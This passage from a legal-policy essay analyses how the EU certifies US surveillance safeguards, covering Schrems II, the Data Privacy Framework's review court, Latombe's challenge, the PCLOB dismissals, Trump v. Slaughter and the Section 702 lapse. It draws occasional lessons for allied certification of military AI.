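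The Ombudsperson failed for related reasons, under the Charter's right to a remedy before an independent tribunal. John Kerry's letter described the Ombudsperson as independent of the intelligence agencies, but it also said that the official reported directly to the Secretary of State, who would ensure that the work was free from improper influence. The Secretary appointed the Ombudsperson, who was part of the State Department, and the Commission had identified no special protection against dismissal, so the guarantee of independence from the executive was in effect a promise by one of its members.

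The judges also found no power that would let the Ombudsperson bind the intelligence agencies. The American government had promised to correct any breach that came to light, but the judges treated this as a political commitment, with no legal safeguards that a complainant could rely on. The Commission itself had reported that Executive Order 12333 offered no redress, and the judges held that this gap alone ruled out finding American protection equivalent to the right to an effective remedy.

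The Court of Justice therefore drew most of its reasons from the Commission's decision, the letters attached to it, and one answer from the American government. It used the expert evidence from Dublin mainly as background. The trial's purpose had been to give the Irish court grounds for its doubts and the United States a proper chance to answer them. As with Safe Harbour, the documents that mattered most were public.

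Because American candour about bulk collection became a reason for annulling the certificate, other governments might decide to write vaguer letters. Silence would not have helped the United States much, however, because the Commission must establish that protection is adequate, and Safe Harbour fell because it contained no finding on state access. A certifier can reduce the temptation to be vague by making clear that it will refuse a certificate to a state that does not answer its questions, and by giving a state that admits a gap time to close it.

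The ruling on PPD-28 is also relevant to military AI, where internal directives usually set the limits. An army cannot realistically be expected to let people it regards as enemies sue before it attacks them, but an ally can ask whether anyone besides the officials who issued a directive could compel the armed forces to follow it. If nobody else could, the assurance depends on the continued goodwill of the ministry that gave it. An inspector or judge with secure tenure and the power to halt the use of a system would make the assurance stronger, even if no foreigner could start a case.

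### European agencies and the double standard

The American complaint of a double standard rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". In Schrems II the Court of Justice held that this provision concerns only the EU's own members, so the GDPR still applied to Facebook's transfers.

That settles the question of jurisdiction, but whether the ruling was fair depends on the standard of comparison. The Irish High Court had asked whether it should measure American protection against EU law or against the national laws of member states, and whether the states' actual practices in national security should count. The Court of Justice chose the GDPR, read in the light of the Charter. It reasoned that the validity and meaning of EU law cannot depend on national law, and that the GDPR exists to give people the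 same high level of protection throughout the EU. This reasoning is orthodox, but it meant that the court did not have to ask whether a European intelligence service would pass the test. The United States had to match the standard written in EU law, and evidence that several European agencies fell short of it would have made no difference.

The court partly answered the charge of hypocrisy in *Privacy International*, decided on 6 October 2020. The case concerned a British law that let ministers order telecommunications companies to give records of everyone's communications to the security and intelligence agencies. The British government invoked Article 4(2). The court held that EU law applied because the state was making companies process data, and that EU law prohibited such general and indiscriminate transfers even for national security.

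The companion judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies retain such records. The judges rejected general retention as a routine precaution but allowed it for a limited period if a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. They set similar conditions for a French programme that made companies run automated analysis on their users' records to look for signs of terrorism. A person must also re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against the individual, an unusual case of EU law requiring human review of a member state's automated analysis for national security.

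The two rulings considerably weaken the double-standard objection but do not fully answer it, because they apply only when a state obliges a company to retain, analyse or hand over data. When an agency intercepts communications with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a company, the rules on electronic communications do not apply, and the limits come mainly from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2021 that states may intercept communications in bulk if they provide sufficient safeguards. Much of what the NSA does under Executive Order 12333 resembles such direct interception. If a European intelligence service tapped a cable in the Atlantic without a company's help, the Court of Justice could not apply the test that Privacy Shield failed.

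Member states also have some discretion in applying the rulings. The French government asked its highest administrative court, the Council of State, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Council of State refused in April 2021, but held that the threats facing France justified continued general retention of communications records, so long as the government regularly reassessed the threats. France could therefore lawfully keep much of its system under the exception for serious threats.

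The critics are therefore right that the EU asks more of the United States in some areas than it can require of its own members, although those members do answer to a European court, contrary to what the critics suggest. This imbalance is a practical obstacle to any similar scheme for AI. The Commission can assess an American promise about surveillance, but it cannot make a matching promise about French or Polish intelligence because it has no authority over how those countries' services work. If the United States asked for reciprocal limits on the use of AI in intelligence, it would have to obtain them from each government separately and find its own way to check them.

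### The cost of annulment

The judges ended Privacy Shield immediately, without a transitional period for the more than 5,000 companies that had joined it. They reasoned that companies would not face a legal vacuum, since the GDPR still allows some transfers without an adequacy decision, for example when a person gives explicit consent after learning of the risks.

The judges upheld the standard contractual clauses, but made them harder to use. Before sending data, a company must now check in each case whether the destination's law gives adequate protection. If it does not, the company must either add safeguards that make up for the shortfall or stop the transfer. If it does neither, the regulator must stop the transfer. Individual businesses therefore had to make much the same assessment that the Commission had just got wrong, without the letters from American officials that the Commission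 had received.

The European Data Protection Board then advised companies on what might count as an additional safeguard. It accepted strong encryption if the keys stayed in Europe, because an agency that seized the data could not read it. But it found no effective technical measure for cases where the American company needed to read the data to provide its service. The telephone records sent to an ally raise the same difficulty. Encryption would prevent the ally from running them through targeting software, but it would also prevent its analysts from using them for the purpose both governments had agreed on.

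One feature of the clauses would be easier to adapt to an intelligence agreement. The importer confirms that it has no reason to believe that local law prevents it from keeping its promises. It must promptly tell the exporter if a change in that law is likely to undermine them, and the exporter may then suspend the transfers. An intelligence agreement could require a government to give the same notice when it changes its rules on AI. This would not reveal a change that a government concealed, but an honest government could no longer justify its silence by saying that nobody had asked.

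Enforcement against Facebook took almost three more years. In 2020 the Irish regulator sent the company a preliminary order to stop its transfers, and Facebook challenged the procedure in the High Court, which ruled against it in May 2021. The regulator also faced a large bill, because Costello had ordered it to pay most of the costs of the earlier litigation. Costello held that refusing Schrems his full costs would be a "grave injustice", according to The Irish Times' *Data Commissioner faces large costs bill in 'most unusual' Facebook case*. A system that depends on individual complaints needs a rule like this, since few people could risk paying for 21 days of expert evidence about a foreign country's laws.

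In May 2023 the regulator fined Meta, formerly Facebook, €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States under the contractual clauses, and ordered it to suspend future transfers within about five months. The regulator had not proposed a fine, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it. Meta could not amend Section 702 or give anyone the right to sue the NSA, but the penalty gave it a strong reason to want Washington to change its rules. Meta did not have to stop the transfers, because on 10 July 2023, before the deadline expired, the Commission again found American protection adequate, this time relying on a new review court in place of the Ombudsperson.

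## The Data Privacy Framework and its review court

The Commission based its 2023 finding on two American texts, both dated 7 October 2022. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) set new rules for signals intelligence, which covers the interception of communications. The Department of Justice's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022), a regulation signed by the Attorney General, created a body to decide foreigners' complaints about such surveillance. Both texts carried out commitments the United States made in March 2022, when the two sides announced the new Data Privacy Framework. Companies still join by certifying themselves to the Commerce Department, and more than 3,700 were participating in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

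### New limits on collection

In 2020 the Court of Justice objected that American rules did not define clearly enough how far surveillance could go, so the order lists twelve permitted purposes. These range from countering terrorism and espionage to understanding climate change, public health risks and "geographic rivalry". Agencies may not collect signals intelligence to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, gender or religion, or to give American companies a commercial advantage. Because one permitted purpose is assessing the capabilities and intentions of foreign governments, the list still covers most of what an intelligence service would want to do, and the tests that apply within it matter more than the list itself.

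An agency must determine that the collection is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority". It must keep the collection proportionate to that priority, taking account of people's privacy whatever their nationality, and consider less intrusive sources such as diplomatic reports and public information. The Director of National Intelligence draws up the priorities for the president and must obtain an assessment of each one from the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works in the director's office. In narrow circumstances, such as when a new need is too urgent for this process, the president or the head of an agency can set a priority directly.

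The order uses necessity and proportionality as legal terms, which PPD-28 did not, and EU law also uses these tests. But the Department of Justice regulation requires the Review Court to interpret the order only in light of American law and legal tradition, including Supreme Court decisions on deference to national security officials. The order also keeps PPD-28's phrase "as tailored as feasible". An agency could therefore meet the American test of necessity and still fail the stricter European one.

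Bulk collection remains lawful, but an agency must first determine that it cannot reasonably obtain the information by targeting particular people or accounts. It may then use the data for only six purposes: countering terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime. These limits do not apply to data that an agency gathers without identifiers for the first technical phase of a targeted operation and then promptly deletes.

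Some of the order's rules may be secret. The president can add purposes to either list and keep the additions unpublished if disclosure would endanger national security. A clause near the end also lets the heads of agencies issue guidance, which may be classified, on which of their activities the order covers. The civil liberties officer and the Review Court must treat this guidance as "authoritative and binding". The clause may be harmless, since its stated aim is to give the order the same scope as PPD-28. However, it lets an agency help define the court's jurisdiction over that agency, and a foreign certifier cannot read the guidance if it is classified.

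### A complaint from Lyon

The Court of Justice had also found that foreigners could not enforce the rules, and that the Ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the agencies. The new framework includes a two-stage complaint process to address these findings.

Suppose a teacher in Lyon suspects that American agencies have unlawfully read emails she sent through an American company. She writes to the French data protection authority, explaining why she suspects this, how her data reached the United States and what she wants done. She does not have to show that anyone intercepted the emails to have standing. But she must act for herself, so a campaign group cannot use the procedure to challenge a surveillance programme in general. The authority checks her identity and forwards the complaint to Washington.

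The civil liberties officer investigates first. The director may not interfere and may dismiss the officer over a complaint only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty. If an agency has broken American law in a way that harmed the teacher's privacy, the officer can order the agency to stop collecting her data, delete what it holds or recall intelligence reports that contain her data. The agency must comply, but the decision is classified. The teacher learns only that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to an order for "appropriate remediation".

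The teacher then has 60 days to ask the Review Court, through the French authority, to review the decision. There is no fee, but she cannot read the decision she is challenging. An office in the Justice Department selects three judges by rotation. The presiding judge appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who argues for the teacher's interests but is not her lawyer. The advocate sees the classified file and can send her written questions, but only after the Justice Department has checked with the intelligence agencies that the questions reveal no secrets.

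The Data Protection Review Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) give the civil liberties officer 30 days to hand over the file. The agency responds to the teacher's application, the special advocate makes a submission, and the agency may reply. The advocate cannot add facts to the file, but can argue from it and suggest that the judges ask the officer for more information. Almost everything the judges learn about the surveillance therefore comes from the intelligence community. Its members must correct any material error or omission as soon as they discover it.

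The judges decide by majority whether the officer's finding was legally correct and supported by "substantial evidence". If it fails either test, they issue their own decision, after asking the agencies how a proposed remedy would affect their operations. Their ruling binds the agencies and the rest of the government, but it applies only to the teacher's complaint. Later panels may consult it but do not have to follow it. Even a ruling that an entire practice was unlawful would not by itself protect anyone else. However, the judges must report possible breaches of the rules that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court supervises, and the Justice Department must pass these reports on to that court.

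The teacher then receives the same either-or sentence, now with the Review Court's name in it. An agency can also ask the court to overturn a finding in her favour, in which case nobody may tell her that the review took place or how it ended.

The court has a sound reason for sending a standard reply. If it told everyone who was not under surveillance that they had nothing to worry about, a foreign spy who received a vaguer letter could infer that he was being watched. But the replies are no evidence of how well the court works, because it would send the same letters whether it upheld every complaint or rejected them all. Neither the order nor the regulation requires anyone to publish how often the judges find a violation. The Commerce Department must ask at least every five years whether information about a complaint has been declassified, but five years is a long time for a certifier to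 wait.

A similar procedure could handle a complaint that an ally had run someone's telephone records through targeting software, because a judge with a security clearance could inspect the system's logs without revealing them to the other government. Yearly totals of complaints and violations would give that government some evidence that the procedure worked. With enough complaints, the totals would reveal little about any individual case.

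### American certification of Europe

The order also has the United States certify other states. Europeans can use the complaint route only if the Attorney General has designated their country, or a "regional economic integration organization" such as the EU, as a qualifying state. To qualify, a state must have laws that require "appropriate safeguards" when its own intelligence services handle Americans' data transferred there, and it must permit commercial data transfers to the United States or be expected to do so. The designation must also advance American national interests. The Attorney General can revoke it with immediate effect if any of these conditions ceases to hold.

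This partly answers the American complaint of a double standard, because the Attorney General can examine each member state's surveillance laws directly. But the American test is much looser than essential equivalence. The order does not define "appropriate safeguards" and explicitly makes the national interest a condition of the finding, whereas the Court of Justice expects the Commission to certify protection regardless of EU trade policy.

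Revocation would take the right to complain away from European citizens, which would probably make the Commission's adequacy decision impossible to defend, but it would not restrain a European intelligence service. Each side can therefore damage an arrangement that benefits both. Two governments could use the same structure for limits on military AI, with each certifying the other under its own procedure, without a joint institution. The obvious danger is that two certifiers who both want the data to flow will trade lenient findings.

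### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the adequacy decision, suing as an ordinary user of online platforms. He went directly to the court in Luxembourg, whereas Schrems had begun with a complaint in Ireland. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that Latombe therefore had to show both that the decision was wrong and that it affected him directly. Ireland and the United States intervened in support of the Commission, which argued that he had no right to sue. The judges did not decide that question because they thought his case failed anyway, and they dismissed it on 3 September 2025 (General Court of the European Union, *Arrêt du Tribunal (dixième chambre élargie)*, 2025).

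Latombe's main argument was that the Review Court was an arm of the executive. The Attorney General appoints its judges to renewable four-year terms after consulting the Commerce Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the Oversight Board. The General Court pointed out that judges cannot have worked for the executive in the two years before their appointment. The Attorney General may dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, and neither the Attorney General nor the agencies may interfere with their work. The General Court did not think the civil liberties officer's position inside the intelligence community mattered, because the Review Court could replace the officer's decisions with its own.

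Latombe also noted that the regulation exempts the judges only from the Attorney General's "day-to-day supervision", which seems to allow other kinds. The General Court replied that the ban on interference and the protection against dismissal addressed this concern. That answer is reasonable for a judge in the middle of a case but weaker for one who hopes for another four-year term, because the Attorney General decides on reappointment and the judgment does not discuss what effect that might have.

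The Charter's guarantee of a tribunal "previously established by law" raised a harder question, because the Attorney General had created the Review Court by regulation and Congress had passed no statute. The General Court acknowledged that the phrase is meant to keep the organisation of the courts out of the executive's discretion and under laws passed by a legislature. But it held that the founding text's legal form was not decisive, because the United States needed to provide only essentially equivalent protection. The text had to contain enough guarantees of independence from the executive.

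The General Court found that the order and regulation did. The Attorney General had delegated the power to decide these complaints, and US Supreme Court case law bound the executive to that delegation while the regulation remained in force. The review court also lacked the Ombudsperson's two defects, since its judges were protected against dismissal and could issue binding decisions. The General Court added that *Schrems II* did not require an ordinary court and allowed another "body" with equivalent guarantees.

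### Review after bulk collection

The case dealt with a narrower range of surveillance than its predecessors. The parties agreed that American agencies may carry out only targeted collection inside the United States, so the General Court set Section 702 aside and considered only bulk collection of data in transit from the EU to the United States. No judge or independent authority has to approve this collection in advance. Latombe argued that *Schrems II* required prior approval, because in that case the Court of Justice had condemned access to data in transit without any judicial review.

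The General Court replied that the earlier judgment did not mention prior approval. In its view, the judgment as a whole required at least that a court could later review the decision to authorise bulk collection, and the Review Court could now do so. The judges also relied on the order's six purposes, the preference for targeted collection and the other oversight bodies.

This reading of *Schrems II* is plausible, but the Review Court only partly fits it. The court acts only on an application about a particular person's complaint, and it can order a remedy only for that person. It could find that an instance of bulk collection broke the order's rules, since it may consider breaches of the order. But it cannot end the collection for everybody, and if no case reaches it, nobody reviews the authorisation by this route.

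The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch* caused more difficulty. It had listed approval by an independent authority at the outset among the safeguards for bulk interception, along with supervision and later review. The General Court accepted that the case was relevant, but reasoned that prior approval was one element of a larger system and that safeguards were less necessary during initial collection than when analysts searched the data or read messages. It therefore concluded that the lack of prior approval alone did not make American protection inadequate.

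The argument is sound about where the intrusion is greatest, but it is a less convincing reason to do without prior approval, which the human rights court had required at the same early stage that the General Court was considering. Essential equivalence allows substitutes, but this one comes after the agency has the data, and nobody tells the people concerned that the agency has it.

Latombe also objected to the president's power to add purposes secretly. The General Court answered that the president could use this power only in response to new national security needs, and would normally have to publish the change, as the United States confirmed at the hearing. The order's other safeguards and the complaint route would apply in any case. The Review Court could therefore check whether an agency had kept to a secret purpose, but the people affected could not know the rule the court was applying.

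### Texts as evidence

The General Court took its account of American law mainly from the Commission's decision, which summarised the order and regulation, and from the parties' answers to its questions. Nobody presented expert witnesses like those who had testified in Dublin. The court repeatedly noted that Latombe had not contested a particular description. The judgment mentions no complaint that the Review Court had decided. There could have been few or none by July 2023, because the complaint route covers only data sent to the United States after the Attorney General's designation took effect. The judges cited the Schrems I requirement that protection prove effective in practice, but they could examine only how the protection was designed.

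Relying on a summary is risky even when the texts are public. According to the judgment, the Oversight Board must check every year whether the complaint system works, and the Attorney General and the intelligence agencies must implement all its recommendations. The Biden administration's order is weaker on both points. Under the order, the Board "is encouraged" to conduct the annual review, and officials must "implement or otherwise address" its recommendations. The first phrase may reflect the Board's independence, which would make a command awkward. The Board did accept the order's separate invitation to review the agencies' new procedures, and PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025) presents the results. But a voluntary review gives a certifier less assurance than a compulsory one, and an official who must "address"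 a recommendation may be able to reject it with reasons.

Another part of the case concerned AI directly. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but the adequacy decision contained no equivalent general right. The Commission relied on American laws for sectors such as credit, housing and employment, and on a 2018 study that had found no evidence of companies in Privacy Shield making such decisions. Latombe objected that AI had developed too quickly for the study to remain useful. The General Court rejected this because he had offered no evidence that companies had started making such decisions since 2018, and had not adequately explained why progress in AI made the study irrelevant. A 2019 Commission report had supported the study's findings.

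The dispute concerned companies, not intelligence agencies, but it shows that a certificate for a fast-moving technology can rest on old evidence if the challenger has to update it. When the Commission adopted the decision, its evidence was about four years old and predated ChatGPT. Outsiders can rarely prove how a company makes decisions, and they have even less chance of proving how an army does. A certificate for military AI should therefore set a date on which its technical evidence expires unless the certified state renews it.

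### The law as it stood in July 2023

The General Court examined the adequacy decision only on the facts and law that existed when the Commission adopted it, as is usual in actions to annul an EU measure. It therefore did not consider anything that had happened in Washington since January 2025, including the changes at the Oversight Board, although the hearing took place in April 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Protection des données* (2025), therefore specifies that the United States ensured adequate protection at the date of adoption.

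Yet Schrems I had said that a court reviewing an adequacy decision must also take account of later events. The General Court cited that judgment on the need for strict review but did not discuss this passage. The reason may be that the two cases reached court by different routes. Latombe directly challenged whether the Commission had acted lawfully in July 2023, whereas a regulator or national court handling a complaint like Schrems's needs to know whether it can rely on the decision now. If this explanation is right, an adequacy decision can survive a direct challenge and still fall later because of changes the first court refused to consider.

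In the meantime, protection against later change depends on the Commission. The adequacy decision requires it to monitor American law continuously and to suspend, amend or repeal its finding if necessary. The General Court gave this duty as one of its reasons for rejecting the challenge to the Review Court's independence. The duty is useful, but it relies on the Commission to notice when its own finding has failed, even though the Commission has a commercial interest in keeping that finding. In November 2026, Duball reported that a Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, had said of the litigation that the Commission would "continue to defend the system that we have put in place".

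### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing judges do not ensure the Review Court's independence, and that the General Court was wrong to disregard the formal nature of the text that created it. He also argues that bulk collection needs prior approval, and that the president's power to add purposes secretly conflicts with the requirement of clear rules. He wants the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision or send the case back to the General Court.

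The ground about the founding text has the widest implications. It is strong because the American guarantees protect the Review Court from interference but not from abolition. An Attorney General who dislikes a ruling cannot overturn it or dismiss the judges who made it. But the president can revoke the order, and the Attorney General can then repeal the regulation, without a vote in Congress. In Fearon's terms, the Review Court partly addresses the problem of hidden information, because its judges can read the files, but it leaves the commitment problem largely unsolved.

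The Commission's side can reply that legislatures repeal statutes too, and that the essential equivalence standard lets a foreign country use its own methods. *Schrems II* also helps Latombe less than one might expect, because the Court of Justice criticised PPD-28 for giving people no rights they could enforce in court, not for being issued by a president. The Court did not hold that only an act of Congress could create a satisfactory remedy.

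A statute is still better evidence of commitment, because repealing it would require a public vote in both chambers of Congress, which takes time and gives the other side warning. If the Court of Justice requires legislation, the US government will need Congress to repair the Framework. If the Court accepts the executive order and regulation, certification will continue to depend on rules that a president can withdraw, and on the Commission's willingness to respond when that happens.

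Latombe's appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, with no sign of an Advocate General's opinion. Because an appeal is confined to points of law, the court is unlikely to examine what has happened in Washington since 2023. Schrems may bring those events before it in a separate challenge. According to Duball, Schrems's lawyers were drafting one in August 2026, based partly on a US Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss a member of the FTC without cause.

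## American oversight after the Framework was approved

The Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, while Joe Biden was president. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and has left Biden's order on signals intelligence in force. But the Framework also relies on institutions and laws outside the order, several of which have changed. Trump removed most of the Oversight Board within days of taking office. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the independence of the FTC, which enforces the participating companies' promises, and Section 702 lapsed because Congress had not renewed it.

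### One member left on the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or be dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump also removed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that he accused none of them of wrongdoing. The removals left the Board without a quorum. Its only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

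The Board matters to Europe because its members can read classified files and because the Framework gives it a role in choosing the Review Court's judges and checking the complaint system.

LeBlanc and Felten sued over their dismissal. The statute governing the Board does not mention dismissal, so the court had to decide whether Congress had implicitly protected members from it. Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 21 May 2025 that it had, and ordered the government to reinstate both. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee.

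Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges said that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to dismiss officials. Courts had occasionally inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the Board analyses what the executive does and gives advice. LeBlanc and Felten had warned that the Board could not do its work without a quorum. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar warnings about other agencies and still suspended orders reinstating their members.

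The two men later pointed out that Congress had deleted wording under which members served at the president's "pleasure" and given members fixed, staggered terms, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). This is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but it may not satisfy judges who expect explicit words in the statute.

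The appeals court then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute about the FTC. The appeals court had apparently still not ruled on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged it to side with the Board. A ruling for the Board may now come too late to restore the quorum, because Walton's order let Felten serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest. The court could therefore reinstate only LeBlanc, which would leave the Board with two members.

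None of this changed the text of the Board's statute. When the Commission approved the Framework, it could have seen that the statute gave members no explicit protection against dismissal. European officials could also follow the removals as they happened, through the press and court filings. But they cannot know what a full Board would have found since then in files they are not allowed to read.

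The Board still publishes reports, under a policy its members adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. Its staff issued the most relevant one, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), on 2 April. A Board with a quorum approved the project in December 2024, but no Board with a quorum has voted on the finished report. The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools, and that the NSA had followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024. They also found that FBI searches for Americans' communications had fallen from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. They thought this decline might be partly harmful, because agents who fear audits or discipline could miss a threat by not running a search.

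Civil liberties groups rejected the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the work of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A Board spokesperson replied that professional staff were producing its reports under rules that predated the removals. The staff can evidently still criticise an agency, since another report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

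The Section 702 report offers Europeans little reassurance. The NSA's compliance rate comes from assessments by the ODNI and the Justice Department. It measures whether the agency followed its own rules, which could still be too loose for EU law. The FBI figures concern Americans. A full Board could also have published a dissent, which would have shown outsiders which evidence was open to dispute.

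On 20 July 2026 Williams met Michael McGrath, the European Commissioner responsible for the Framework, to discuss the Board's "continuing role" under Biden's order. The appeals court's reasoning would allow the president to dismiss her at any time.

### The FTC under presidential control

The FTC's independence seemed more secure because its statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. Trump nevertheless dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter because he considered her work "inconsistent with (the) Administration's priorities", according to IAPP's *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal and overruled the 1935 precedent. It reasoned that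 the president must be able to control the FTC because the agency exercises executive power when it makes rules, enforces them and decides cases.

LeBlanc and Felten have so far lost because Congress did not explicitly protect them from removal. Slaughter lost despite having that protection. It is uncertain whether Congress could now protect a purely advisory board by amending its statute.

A certifier reading the American statutes in 2023 could not have found this change in the law. The Supreme Court had given a warning sign in 2020, when it described the exception for independent agencies as narrow, but the FTC's protection was still valid when the European Commission relied on it. A foreign government that certifies an ally's legal safeguards therefore has to monitor the ally's courts as well as its legislature.

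Schrems's campaign group, noyb, responded on the day of the ruling. According to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the EU treaties and the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so another country must have one too for its protection to be essentially equivalent. By noyb's count, the Commission had relied on the FTC for this role 259 times in a single decision. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

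The Commission wrote that the president could remove FTC commissioners only for the three reasons in the statute, which is no longer true. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, identified this passage in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to McGrath on the board's behalf. She reminded McGrath that the GDPR makes an independent supervisory authority one of the key elements of an adequacy assessment. On 31 July, she asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected its decision, but did not ask it to suspend the Framework.

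Officials from both sides responded at a conference in November, Duball reported. Alex Greenstein, who runs the Framework at the US Commerce Department, said he saw no practical impact because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and had a duty to do so. He added that few complaints would reach the FTC anyway, since a complainant first goes to the company, then to an independent dispute body and then, if necessary, to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework rather than government access to data, and that the Commission's assessment was "ongoing".

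Klingvall is right that the FTC does not restrain surveillance, as the Safe Harbour case showed. But the European Commission's decision covers both government access and companies' handling of data, and the GDPR requires independent supervision of companies.

Greenstein's answer is weaker, because nobody disputed that the FTC kept its powers. The concern is that commissioners may hesitate to use them against a company the president favours. Talus's letter does not allege that this has happened. Outsiders would find such hesitation hard to detect, because an agency may never have to explain why it decided not to open an investigation.

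The ruling also raised doubts about the Review Court, but *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, by Propp, Swire and a co-author, argues that the complaint system survives.

### Section 702 after its expiry date

The latest two-year renewal of Section 702 was due to end in April 2026, and Congress extended it only to 12 June. By that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026), Democrats were blocking a further extension in protest at Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, whom they saw as a loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The deadline passed, and the statute's repeal took effect automatically.

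The surveillance continued under a transition clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the clause keeps "any order, authorization, or directive" under Section 702 in effect until its own expiry date. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the latest annual certification on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. American companies must still hand over data, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. They are still protected from liability for complying.

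The government's legal position looks strong because the surveillance court interpreted a similar clause in an earlier law the same way in 2008. It is still unclear whether agencies may add new targets under a certification that remains in force after the statute has expired, a question Defense One (2026) raised in June. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

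Europeans could follow the lapse in Congress, but they cannot read the ruling that allows collection to continue. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued on 24 November. The group says the government had to declassify and release the March ruling within 180 days, by 13 September. In October the ODNI agreed to fast-track the group's request for the document, then stopped replying. A year earlier, the office released the equivalent opinion on 12 September (ODNI, 2025).

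The missing ruling appears to contain criticism. A US senator says the court "found major compliance problems", and The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process intercepted messages. A state that sends telephone records to an ally faces a similar problem. It would want to know if a judge had objected to the ally's analysis software, but an accurate summary of the ally's statutes would not include that. The ODNI still publishes yearly surveillance statistics, though the number of targets does not show whether a court found violations.

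If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose communications they now collect under Section 702. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would considerably improve privacy protection for most Europeans.

However, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in June to find other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A European certifier therefore should not assume that repealing a surveillance law reduces surveillance. Collection on the president's authority alone could leave Europeans worse off, since Privacy Shield was struck down partly because no court reviewed surveillance under Executive Order 12333.

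Renewal was still undecided in late November. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA had asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the arrival of a new Democratic majority, which was more likely to demand reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that some Democrats supported early renewal, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner.

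More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want agencies to obtain a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. Agencies could still search for Europeans' communications without a warrant under that reform.

### Why the Commission has not suspended the Framework

The Commission has so far stood by the Framework, despite its duty to monitor American law and act on changes. In March 2025, two months after Trump removed most of the Oversight Board's members, McGrath said that Europe remained committed to the Framework and that the FTC's chair supported it (The Record, *European lawmaker says EU is committed to continuing data transfers to US*, 2025). In April the Commission told the European Parliament that it did not currently intend to suspend or repeal the decision, relying mainly on Biden's order. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025)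 called that answer evasive.

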